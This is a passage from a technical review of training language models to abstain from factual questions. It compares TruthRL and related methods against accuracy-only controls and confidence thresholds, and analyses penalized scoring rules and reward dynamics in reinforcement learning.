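| TruthRL, reward 0 | 55.8% | 26.93% | 31.29% | 31.46% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 55.4% | 27.33% | 30.97% | 31.18% | 26.97% | 25.88% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

The control was hardly necessary for judging R-Tuning and UCPO, because a semantic-entropy threshold on the untuned model already had lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine combinations and lower risk than UCPO in eight. A developer who wanted fewer wrong answers at those coverages would have done better, on average, to filter the untuned model's answers than to train it with either method.

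The 8-point gap between R-Tuning and the control with a probe is harder to interpret. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning and the control used reinforcement learning, so the gap combines the effects of the abstention labels and the training algorithm. The algorithm can have a large effect. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for accuracy alone on Natural Questions, with no written reasoning. The model got 30.2% right before training, 29.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and 46.4% after reinforcement learning. A fair control for R-Tuning would be supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers, without the sentences about certainty.

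The control for TruthRL, the main competitor, uses the same algorithm to train the model for accuracy, without training it to abstain. TruthRL with a reward of 0 beat the untuned model with semantic entropy by 4.4 points. The control, using the same confidence score as the untuned model, beat it by 3.9 points. With a probe, the control's mean risk was 0.9 points lower than TruthRL's.

Across all three TruthRL rewards, the control with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its mean risk over all 27 was 1.5 points lower. Most of this advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the control had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, it had lower risk in eight of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's (about 0.7 points higher on Qwen2.5 and 0.1 points lower on Llama). With semantic entropy in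 place of the probe, the control's risk was 2.40 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B and 0.94 points higher on the other two models.

Qwen3-8B is the only one of the three built as a reasoning model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approach may become more attractive as such models spread. They may be right, but we can't tell from one model whether reasoning is the cause. For example, Qwen3-8B also had a longer response limit, 2,048 tokens rather than 256.

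The 17 wins in 27 comparisons are weak evidence by themselves. Each of the nine control models appears in three comparisons, usually at nearly the same coverage, so the results are far from independent. Three wins were by less than 0.2 points, and one loss was by 0.04. Given how many questions TruthRL attempted, the standard error of each measured risk is about 0.3 to 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and Terven and colleagues' results on TriviaQA suggest that a new random seed can change which method comes out ahead.

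The two approaches seem about equal on two models, and the control seems clearly better on the third. This is still a weak result for abstention training, since a reward designed to teach a model when to decline should beat a generic accuracy reward with a small classifier added afterward. In these results, it does so only for some combinations of model, dataset and reward, such as Llama on PopQA with a reward of 0, where TruthRL's risk was 2.9 points lower.

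### The same finding in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem earlier. Some of their methods, such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, change a network's structure or training objective so that it learns to classify and reject together, as Rabanser and Papernot describe. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) points out that such methods are hard to compare because one may do better due to better underlying predictions, even if it is no better at rejecting.

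Zhang and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues, who in 2023 traced gains from learned rejection to a stronger classifier. Unlike the accuracy-only control, Feng and colleagues' test kept the network trained with rejection and changed only how images were selected afterward. They ignored the learned rejection mechanism and ranked the images by the network's ordinary classification scores, which gave better results at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. If discarding the mechanism improves selection, it can't be why the network beat its predecessors.

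The same test is only partly possible for a TruthRL model, because the model gives no answer to grade on the questions it declines. A classifier still produces scores for an image it rejects.

### What accuracy training does to confidence scores

The control, accuracy training, raised the share of correct forced answers in every combination, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but several confidence scores became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The decline was largest for Llama, where log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often lost much of their AUROC, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Most changes on the two Qwen models were modest. The probe was comparatively stable, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model.

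Better answers usually outweighed the worse ranking, hence the fall in AURC in 28 of 36 configurations. At matched coverage, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. All nine exceptions used semantic entropy. The worst of them shows up in the risks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions:

| Coverage | Semantic entropy, untuned | Semantic entropy, control | Probe, untuned | Probe, control |
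|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 23.8% |
| 32.5% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| 47.0% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 36.9% |
| 50.6% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 47.1% | 38.6% |

On the untuned model, tightening the semantic entropy cutoff from the most confident 51% of answers to the most confident 15% cuts the error rate by more than half. After accuracy training, a stricter cutoff makes little difference, and the error rate at the lowest coverage is nearly double the untuned model's. The trained model got more questions right overall, so a higher error rate at the same coverage must mean that semantic entropy is worse at selecting its correct answers.

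The likely cause is that the model's answers became more uniform. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that a correctness reward does not depend on how confidently or consistently the model answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that maximizing average reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output. If the untuned model gave the same wrong answer in seven of ten samples and the trained model gives it in all ten, that answer rises to the best possible score. Many answers tied at that score would produce a flat curve like the one in the table.

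Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning for correctness on mathematics and coding problems makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and they argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration. Adding a reward for well-calibrated stated confidence repaired it, and worked better than a separately trained confidence classifier. Both results concern calibration, so they don't establish that the ranking got worse, which is what matters for a matched-coverage comparison. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) provides direct evidence about selection in image classification. It finds that label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces fully certain labels with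 slightly softened ones, makes rejection worse.

Evaluators should recalculate the confidence score and refit any probe after accuracy training. Someone who tested the control only with semantic entropy at 15% coverage on Natural Questions would have concluded that accuracy training does harm. But with a refitted probe, the same model's risk was 4.4 points lower than the untuned model's with its own probe.

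### What "better answers" might mean

The control shows that accuracy training can improve answers about as much as abstention training does, but the improvement could have several causes. The model may recall facts it had already stored but rarely produced, reason more effectively, or give its answers in a form the grader accepts. It may also have learned new facts from the training questions.

Zhang and colleagues dropped questions with unusable outputs, so a trained model can't score higher merely by learning to finish its response or mark its final answer. Subtler changes in wording could still raise its score.

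Yang and colleagues tried to isolate recall. Their models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which largely rules out better reasoning as an explanation. They also removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, even in different words, so the models could not have memorized the answers from the training questions. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward still raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average across three models and three question sets.

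To see where the corrected answers came from, they sampled the untuned model 128 times on each question and counted how often the right answer appeared. They then took the questions that the untuned model got wrong under greedy decoding and checked how many the trained model got right. On Natural Questions:

| Right answers in 128 samples from the untuned model | Share of failed questions corrected by training |
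|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

Corrections were therefore much more common where the model could already produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues also measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. After training, one or two samples did as well as 16 or 32 had before. At 256 samples, the gap between the original and trained models had narrowed substantially. They conclude that training mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and added few new ones.

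Some of the corrected facts in the row for zero right answers may have been stored in the model before tuning. If the untuned model gives the right answer 1% of the time, 128 samples will all miss it with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. A count of zero only shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a right answer is below about 2.3%.

A hit can also mislead, because a model sampled often enough will guess some answers correctly. Suppose a question has 50 plausible answers and the model picks among them uniformly at random. The right one will appear at least once in 128 samples about 92% of the time. The narrowing at 256 samples is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it appears. The number of hits is more informative than whether there are any, and a stronger test would compare how often the right answer appears with how often equally plausible wrong ones do.

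An evaluator could apply the same method to an abstention-trained model by sampling the untuned model many times, with and without written reasoning, on each question whose answer training corrected. If the right answer appears regularly in both conditions, training probably improved recall. If it appears only with reasoning, the trained model may have learned to reason more usefully. If the samples contain the right fact in a form that the grader rejected, training corrected only the format. If the right answer never appears, the evaluator can search the training data for the same fact. Zhang and colleagues describe removing overlapping questions only when they fitted the probe, and only where the text matched, so facts learned in training could account for some of their gains. However, the control and TruthRL trained on the same questions, so this affects both.

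Yang and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that rewarding abstention hinders improvements in recall. They trained separate models on equally large sets of easy, intermediate and very hard questions. Training on the very hard set, for which the untuned model had no right answers in 128 samples, produced 83% of the gain from the full training data, compared with 31% for the easy set. During training, the model occasionally produced a right answer to one of these very hard questions, and the reward reinforced it. TruthRL's reward most favors "I don't know" on these same questions, and each time the model declines, it has one less chance to find the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' published figures aren't enough to test this idea. A good first step would be to compare the forced answers of TruthRL and the control on the questions that TruthRL declines.

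Accuracy training also requires the model to produce some right answers that can be reinforced. On SimpleQA, where Yang and colleagues' three untuned models got only 4% to 5% right, none of their training methods produced a meaningful improvement. The grader must recognize right answers too. When the researchers replaced the language-model grader with exact matching on Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy after training fell from 46.4% to 32.1%, because the reward rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If either problem weakened the accuracy-trained control, abstention training would look better than it is.

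### Where the result may not hold

Zhang and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and its models are small by 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy training still added about 15 points on Natural Questions for models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger models' answers improve too. The control also requires confidence scores to remain useful after that training, which Yang and colleagues did not test at larger sizes.

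Every comparison used short factual answers, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the results don't cover unfamiliar kinds of question. Longer answers would complicate the method because the model may get part of an answer right and decline to give the rest.

None of the models could look anything up. When models can consult documents, many of their errors come from misleading or irrelevant text, so better recall from memory might help much less. Zhang and colleagues list retrieval, larger models and tasks for AI agents as the next things to test.

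## Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers

Comparisons at matched coverage require a model's individual answers and a confidence score for each. Many benchmarks instead publish one overall score per model, which subtracts points for wrong answers. Calculating this score requires only the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, and the penalty gives developers a reason to build models that decline. The score can help an operator choose between systems, but it cannot show whether a gain came from better answers or from selective filtering.

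### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering therefore pays when

p > λ/(1 + λ) = t

The break-even probability t is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls t Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input.

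Dividing all three payoffs by 1 + λ gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer, which is the form Terven and colleagues use. With coverage c and risk r, the average score is

c × [(1 − r)(1 − t) − r × t] = c(1 − r − t)

The average is positive only if precision, 1 − r, is above t. Below that, the model would score higher by declining every question.

The choice of scale can change an average over several penalties, though it cannot change a ranking at a single penalty. When scores are averaged over penalties of 1 and 9, a wrong answer loses five times as many points as a right answer gains on the original scale, but only 2.3 times as many on the second.

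Exams used such rules long before language models did. On a five-option test, a deduction of a quarter point makes blind guessing worth nothing on average, because 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among the tests that have deducted points for errors. These exams state the rule in their instructions, and the paper proposes that benchmarks do the same by adding a sentence to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and gives the penalty, t/(1 − t). (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

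The paper argues that one model could be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Otherwise, a model has to settle on one level of caution, and no model is best at every threshold unless it is always right.

A model that is told the payoffs may still not act on them correctly. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. Their prompt also asked for a confidence level and listed principles such as truthfulness. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right. It therefore averaged 0.34 points per question, more than the −0.05 it would have earned under the same payoffs with a plain prompt, but less than the 0.40 it would have earned by abstaining on every question.

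Given a simpler prompt that only told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions with 78% precision, which would have scored 0.45. With the same instruction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model declined 99.8% of the questions, so one model's results are weak evidence of how another will behave.

### Why a higher score does not identify its cause

The most common penalty is 1, so the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong scores −20. If it declines half the questions at random, it gets about 20 right and 30 wrong, and its score rises to about −10, even though its answers are no better and it has not learned which questions to decline. Declining at random raises the expected score of any model whose precision is below the break-even probability and lowers the expected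 score of any model above it.

The R-Tuning result on CRAG described earlier looks much like this. The model's score rose by 10.1 points, from −17.5 to −7.4, and withholding answers at random at the same coverage would account for 9.5 of those points.

Trying several penalties does not help. The filtering history and the correction history both end with 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so both score 48 − 12λ at every λ. With the full table of transitions, we can split the rise in score:

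rise = (1 + λ)(corrected − broken) + λ(wrong answers withheld) − (right answers withheld)

The penalty then decides how much of the credit each part gets. In the earlier invented example, training corrected 6 answers, broke 2, and withheld 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones:

| Penalty λ | Untuned score | Trained score | Rise | From changed answers | From abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
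| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 16 | 44 |
| 9 | −300 | −120 | 180 | 40 | 140 |

The model behaves identically in all four rows. But a paper that used a penalty of 9 could attribute 78% of the gain to abstention, while one that used a penalty of 1 would attribute 60%.

### How the penalty changes a ranking

The ranking of Zhang and colleagues' two imaginary models depends on λ. Per 100 questions, the cautious model, which answers 5% with 99% precision, scores 4.95 − 0.05λ. The other model, which answers 80% with 90% precision, scores 72 − 8λ. The scores are equal when λ is about 8.4 and t is about 0.89, so the cautious model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

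In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition mathematics problems, with reasoning limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens. When the models had to answer every problem and errors carried no penalty, both improved at similar rates as the limit rose. They then set the penalty for a wrong answer to 1 and withheld answers whose token probability was below 0.95. Both models scored much higher, and R1-32B scored well above s1-32B at the larger limits.

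Thresholding changed no answers, and the two models were about equally accurate beforehand. R1-32B's higher penalized score must therefore come mostly from its confidence score, which separated right answers from wrong ones more usefully at that cutoff. With only 30 problems, though, one answer is worth more than three percentage points.

### A fixed model against a movable cutoff

If a model has a built-in answer rate and gives R right answers and W wrong ones, its score is R − λW, where λ is the penalty for each wrong answer. This score is a straight line in λ. A thresholded model has one such line for each cutoff. An operator who knows λ can choose the cutoff with the highest score, so the model's best score at each λ is given by the highest line there. Together, these best scores form the upper envelope of the lines.

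For the ten ranked answers used earlier to draw a risk-coverage curve, the best cutoffs are:

| Penalty λ | Answers kept | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 − 3λ |
| 0.5 to 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 − λ |
| Above 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A trained model that attempts eight questions and gets six right scores 6 − 2λ. It beats the thresholded model when λ is between 0 and 1, and loses when λ is greater than 1. The envelope always becomes less steep as the penalty rises, because a higher penalty favors cutoffs that let through fewer wrong answers. A fixed model's score is a straight line, which can be above such a curve over only one interval, so the model wins on a single range of penalties, if it wins at all.

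The trained model that attempts five questions and gets four right tied with the thresholded model at matched coverage. But it scores 4 − λ, which is always lower than the 5 − λ that the thresholded model scores by keeping six answers.

The envelope slightly flatters the threshold, since it picks each cutoff using graded test answers, which an operator can't do in deployment.

Zhang and colleagues' published risks allow a rough version of this comparison for TruthRL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Per 1,000 questions, TruthRL gave 609 right answers and 118 wrong ones. The untuned model, with a stricter cutoff on semantic entropy, gave 445 right and 41 wrong. Their scores are equal when the penalty per wrong answer, λ, is about 2.1, and TruthRL scores lower at any higher penalty. At λ = 3, for example, TruthRL scores 255 and the untuned model with the cutoff scores about 320.

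TruthRL scores higher over a narrower range of λ when compared with the accuracy-only control with a probe. The control scores higher at λ = 0, because it gets more questions right when forced to answer. It also scores higher above about λ = 1.65, with a cutoff that gives 505 right answers and 55 wrong ones. At λ = 1, the penalty in TruthRL's own reward, TruthRL scores 491 points and the control's best published cutoff scores 471.

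Deciding which system to deploy is separate from identifying where a gain came from. An operator with a wrong-answer penalty of 3 should prefer the thresholded untuned model to TruthRL here, even though TruthRL improved the answers on the questions it attempted.

### Scores that benchmarks use

Most prominent benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. OpenAI's paper examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could rank "I don't know" below a partly false answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) repeats the argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards unwarranted guessing.

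SimpleQA has an F-score that combines total correct and precision by taking their harmonic mean. With N questions, R right answers and W wrong ones, this simplifies to

F = 2R/(N + R + W)

Random withholding always lowers F on average, which is an advantage over correct minus wrong, but F encourages guessing. One more attempt with probability p of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an expected 2p to the numerator, so it raises F on average when p is greater than F/2. F cannot exceed 1, so the break-even probability is never above 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models. A model with an F-score of 0.30 gains on average from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

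The counts given earlier for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how much the choice of score matters:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Total correct | 24% | 22% |
| F-score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

Total correct puts o4-mini slightly ahead, while the F-score puts it slightly behind and correct minus wrong puts it far behind.

The omniscience index from Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of questions answered wrong from the percentage answered correctly, so a model that declines every question scores 0. In the 2025 results that Che and colleagues cite, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below 0. On the February 2026 figures given earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 30 and its predecessor about 12 if both answered exactly 53% of questions correctly.

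### Using the rule as a training reward

TruthRL's reward is this rule with λ = 1. If the reward for abstaining is s instead of 0, answering pays when p is above (1 + s)/2. Zhang and colleagues' three versions of TruthRL therefore ought to behave very differently:

| Abstention reward s | Equivalent penalty λ | Break-even probability | Mean coverage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 55.4% |
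| 0 | 1 | 50% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 55.4% |

Tripling the break-even probability left average coverage unchanged. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose from 38% at the lowest abstention reward to 46% at the highest, when it should have fallen. With a reward of 0.5, precision was below 75% in six of the nine combinations, so those models would have earned more reward by declining every test question.

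Pan and colleagues tried to improve on TIAR's fixed reward for abstaining by making it depend on the question. If p̂ is the share of a group's attempts that are right, their reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p̂, which runs from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The break-even point is still one half, because attempting earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, which is more than 1 − 2p̂ only when p̂ is above one half. The signal is stronger, though, because the gap between attempting and abstaining doubles.

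Putting this reward directly into GRPO raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the push toward the rare correct answers, and accuracy fell 0.76 points below TruthRL's. Pan and colleagues therefore add 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's score after GRPO has normalized the group, so the other responses' scores don't change.

The evidence that this helps is weak. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets in F1 for abstention (the harmonic mean of the share of abstentions that were warranted and the share of warranted abstentions that the model made). If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, TIAR would still win on 17 or more in over a third of such comparisons. Each result also comes from a single training run. The abstract claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but the results section names only one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

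### Why coverage drops abruptly

In Zhang and colleagues' reward sweep, coverage fell sharply when the abstention reward rose from −1 to −0.9, then changed little as the reward rose further. At −0.9, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the probability of being correct is above 5%, so a model that maximized expected reward would still answer almost everything.

GRPO's normalization may explain both the sudden drop and the flat stretch after it. Suppose a group of five responses has four wrong answers and one abstention. If the reward for abstaining is −1, the same as for a wrong answer, all five tie and the model learns nothing from the group. At −0.9, the abstention is ahead by only 0.1, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it a score of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. The scores would be the same at a reward of 0 or 0.5. In groups with no right answer,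 then, any reward above −1 teaches abstention equally strongly. The size of the reward still matters in groups with a right answer, so normalization may be only part of the cause. Training with the same rewards but without dividing by the standard deviation would test this explanation.

Che and colleagues derive a related effect for models that already decline nearly everything. If a group of G responses contains only one answer, normalization gives that answer a score of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. This makes the effective penalty 1 and the break-even probability 50%. With a stated penalty of 4.5, training would then encourage answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, although their expected score under the stated rule is negative.

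Their main theory explains how a model could end up declining questions it can answer. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is an adjustable number and σ is the logistic function, which converts v to a probability. If q is the chance that its answer is right, training pushes v by

σ′(v) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The terms (1 + λ)q − λ are the expected score for answering. The last term is the usual pull back toward the original model, where v was v₀, with strength β. The factor σ′(v), the slope of σ, multiplies both. It approaches zero as the model gets close to always declining, so both fade and the model can stay stuck there.

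If each question had its own v, only the questions with low q would be drawn toward abstention. But a model shares parameters across questions, so many hard questions can push the model toward abstaining on easy ones too. The average reward rises toward zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like improvement.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training method without GRPO's normalization and a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could nearly always answer correctly, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% right. The median stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, which is good evidence that those questions caused the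 drop.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. In these runs, the model's first token determined whether it answered or declined, so the results may not carry over to models that can decline in any wording or after reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues cite this theory to explain the narrow range of coverage they observed, but it doesn't fit the drop at −0.9. The theory applies only if answering everything scores worse than declining everything. At −0.9, that would require accuracy below 5% when the model must answer every question, and the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got between about 20% and 60% right on the three question sets. The theory also predicts that models will drift toward answering no questions, but their models kept answering a substantial share.

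The remedy Che and colleagues propose is to penalize errors only at deployment. During training the model answers every question and gives a confidence c, and its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A weight α greater than 1 removes the incentive, described earlier, to give bad answers with low confidence. The operator then withholds answers with confidence below t. In three runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. These runs read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear probe, so they don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

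## Evidence from other training methods and question sets

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TruthRL suggest that abstention training beats a good threshold mainly by improving the answers. Other researchers trained a separate selector, changed only the prompt, or rewarded a model for ranking its answers well, and several found that selection improved instead. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies held fixed.

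### A selector trained on unchanged answers

Terven and colleagues trained their learned selector on Qwen3-14B's own answers. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA training questions four times, and the researchers used exact matching to label the 8,000 answers right or wrong. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the same model, to predict these labels from the question and the answer. In the test, the selector chose from the same answers as the P(True) filter.

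At the looser cutoff described earlier, both systems covered about 40% of the TriviaQA test questions, with a risk of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. Because the answers were identical, the answering gain is zero and the whole difference comes from selection. Per 1,000 questions, the selector released about 34 more right answers and 26 fewer wrong ones than the filter.

The extra training labels alone do not explain this. As a control, Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to rescale the original P(True) score, which did no better than the ordinary filter. Rescaling a single score cannot change how it ranks the answers. The selector, which could learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong for which kinds of question, had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True).

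So training can improve selection substantially, but in this case it improved a separate scorer, not the model that answered the questions.

### Reinforcement learning on a small budget

In the same study, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to decline questions itself. The prompt stated a threshold t, and the reward followed the previous section's penalty rule with t as the break-even probability. They trained four variants on 504 questions:

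- Variant A compared each response with the others in a group of four, and always showed a given question with the same threshold.
- Variant B did the same with groups of eight.
- Variant C used groups of eight and showed every question with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%.
- Variant D used the same prompts as C, but the reward always assumed a threshold of 75%.

The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were not used to train the variants. Scores are points per 100 questions, and a system that always abstains scores 0.

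| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions coverage | Natural Questions risk | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, same prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Variant A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −3.8 |
| Variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.6 |
| Variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
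| Variant D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.7 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

All four variants abstained much more often, and their precision on TriviaQA rose from 57% to between 69% and 78%. We can't tell from the counts whether any answers improved. The untuned model got at least 45 of every 100 questions right, while A, B and C attempted 31 or fewer, so a perfect filter on the untuned model's answers could have produced any precision they reached.

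At its looser cutoff, the P(True) filter attempted more questions than A or B and got a smaller share of its attempts wrong. C had a slightly lower risk than the filter but attempted only about 28% of the questions. The selector had almost the same average coverage as B, and its risk was 11 points lower.

The planned comparisons between variants were inconclusive. B did better than A on average, and C did better than both B and D, but all three 99% intervals included zero. In each comparison, at least one of the three seeds showed a difference in the opposite direction.

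The reward may be part of the difficulty. Suppose all eight responses to a question are attempts and only one is right. The right one earns 1 − t and the others earn −t, so it beats their average by 1 whatever the stated threshold t is. The threshold affects learning directly only when a group contains both attempts and abstentions. Terven and colleagues point this out but don't claim that it caused the weak results. They also trained on far fewer questions than the 5,000 to 10,000 that Zhang and colleagues used for each model. Their results show that a modest training run can do worse than a filter that needs little compute, but they are poor evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

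None of the systems beat always abstaining on Natural Questions. The selector ranked answers better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65, but too many of its most confident answers were wrong. At the stricter cutoff, it answered about 4% of the questions and got 34% of those wrong, but breaking even required an error rate below 15%. The filter scored slightly better at that cutoff only because it released a single answer.

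Exact-match grading makes these scores too low. The audit described earlier found 40 right answers marked as wrong, 19 of them from Natural Questions. Correcting the audited labels raised the selector's score on that set from −1.2 to −0.4, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 0.6, so the selector may or may not be better than abstaining there. On TriviaQA, its lead over the filter hardly changed. Other grading errors probably remain, because most responses were not audited and one person reviewed the labels that ChatGPT proposed.

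### Prompts that change selection but not answers

I-CALM is a prompt that uses announced payoffs, confidence ratings and principles, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Zong and colleagues also asked the model for a best guess after every abstention, so they have the forced answers that most abstention studies lack. The forced error rates below are calculated from their published results on PopQA. The last two columns compare I-CALM with a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage.

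| Model | Coverage | Forced error, plain prompt | Forced error, I-CALM | Risk, I-CALM | Risk, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 54% | 55% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 44% | 46% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 69% | 73% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Forced error did not fall for any of the three models, so the lower risk came from selecting which questions to answer. GPT-5 mini would have been wrong on about 80% of the questions it declined, compared with 55% of all questions. The procedure may partly explain the small increases in forced error, since a model might guess less accurately just after declining to answer.

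Whether I-CALM selects better than a threshold depends on the model. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, which they measure as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of that average comes from Llama, which improved by 78%, while Gemini improved by 16% and GPT-5 mini got worse by 8%.

They also plotted risk against the abstention rate for every prompt they tried on GPT-5 mini, and the points fell close to a single curve. This suggests that changing the payoffs and principles mostly moved the model along one tradeoff between coverage and risk, as moving a confidence cutoff does.

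### When better selection and worse answers cancel out

A model can also decline more than half the questions and have almost the same precision as before. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested language models on questions about the video game Minecraft, giving them five passages retrieved from the game's wiki for each question. The available wiki pages contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features added to the game later, so the right response was to admit not knowing.

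The models included Trust-Align 3B and 7B, which their developers had trained to answer from retrieved documents and to abstain when they couldn't. The 3B model correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its baseline, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the 7B model attempted 42.7%.

Thakur and colleagues note that both models were about as accurate as their baselines on the questions they attempted: 52.2% against 50.3% for the smaller model, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the larger. These figures seem to suggest that the models declined answerable questions more or less at random. However, the baseline figures appear to cover the questions that the baselines themselves attempted, which was nearly all of them. The two-term split needs their accuracy on the questions that Trust-Align attempted, which we can work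 out from their accuracy on all questions and on the declined ones:

| | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy, all answerable questions | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Baseline accuracy, questions Trust-Align declined | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| Baseline accuracy, questions Trust-Align attempted | 56.7% | 65.3% |
| Trust-Align accuracy, questions it attempted | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| Filtering effect | +7.6 points | +7.4 points |
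| Answering gain | −4.5 points | −7.9 points |

Selection improved, since both models tended to decline questions that their baselines more often got wrong. But their answers to the remaining questions got worse, which canceled much of the benefit for the 3B model and all of it for the 7B model. With about 300 attempted questions each, the standard error of the answering gain is about 3 points, so the 7B model's loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3B model's could be.

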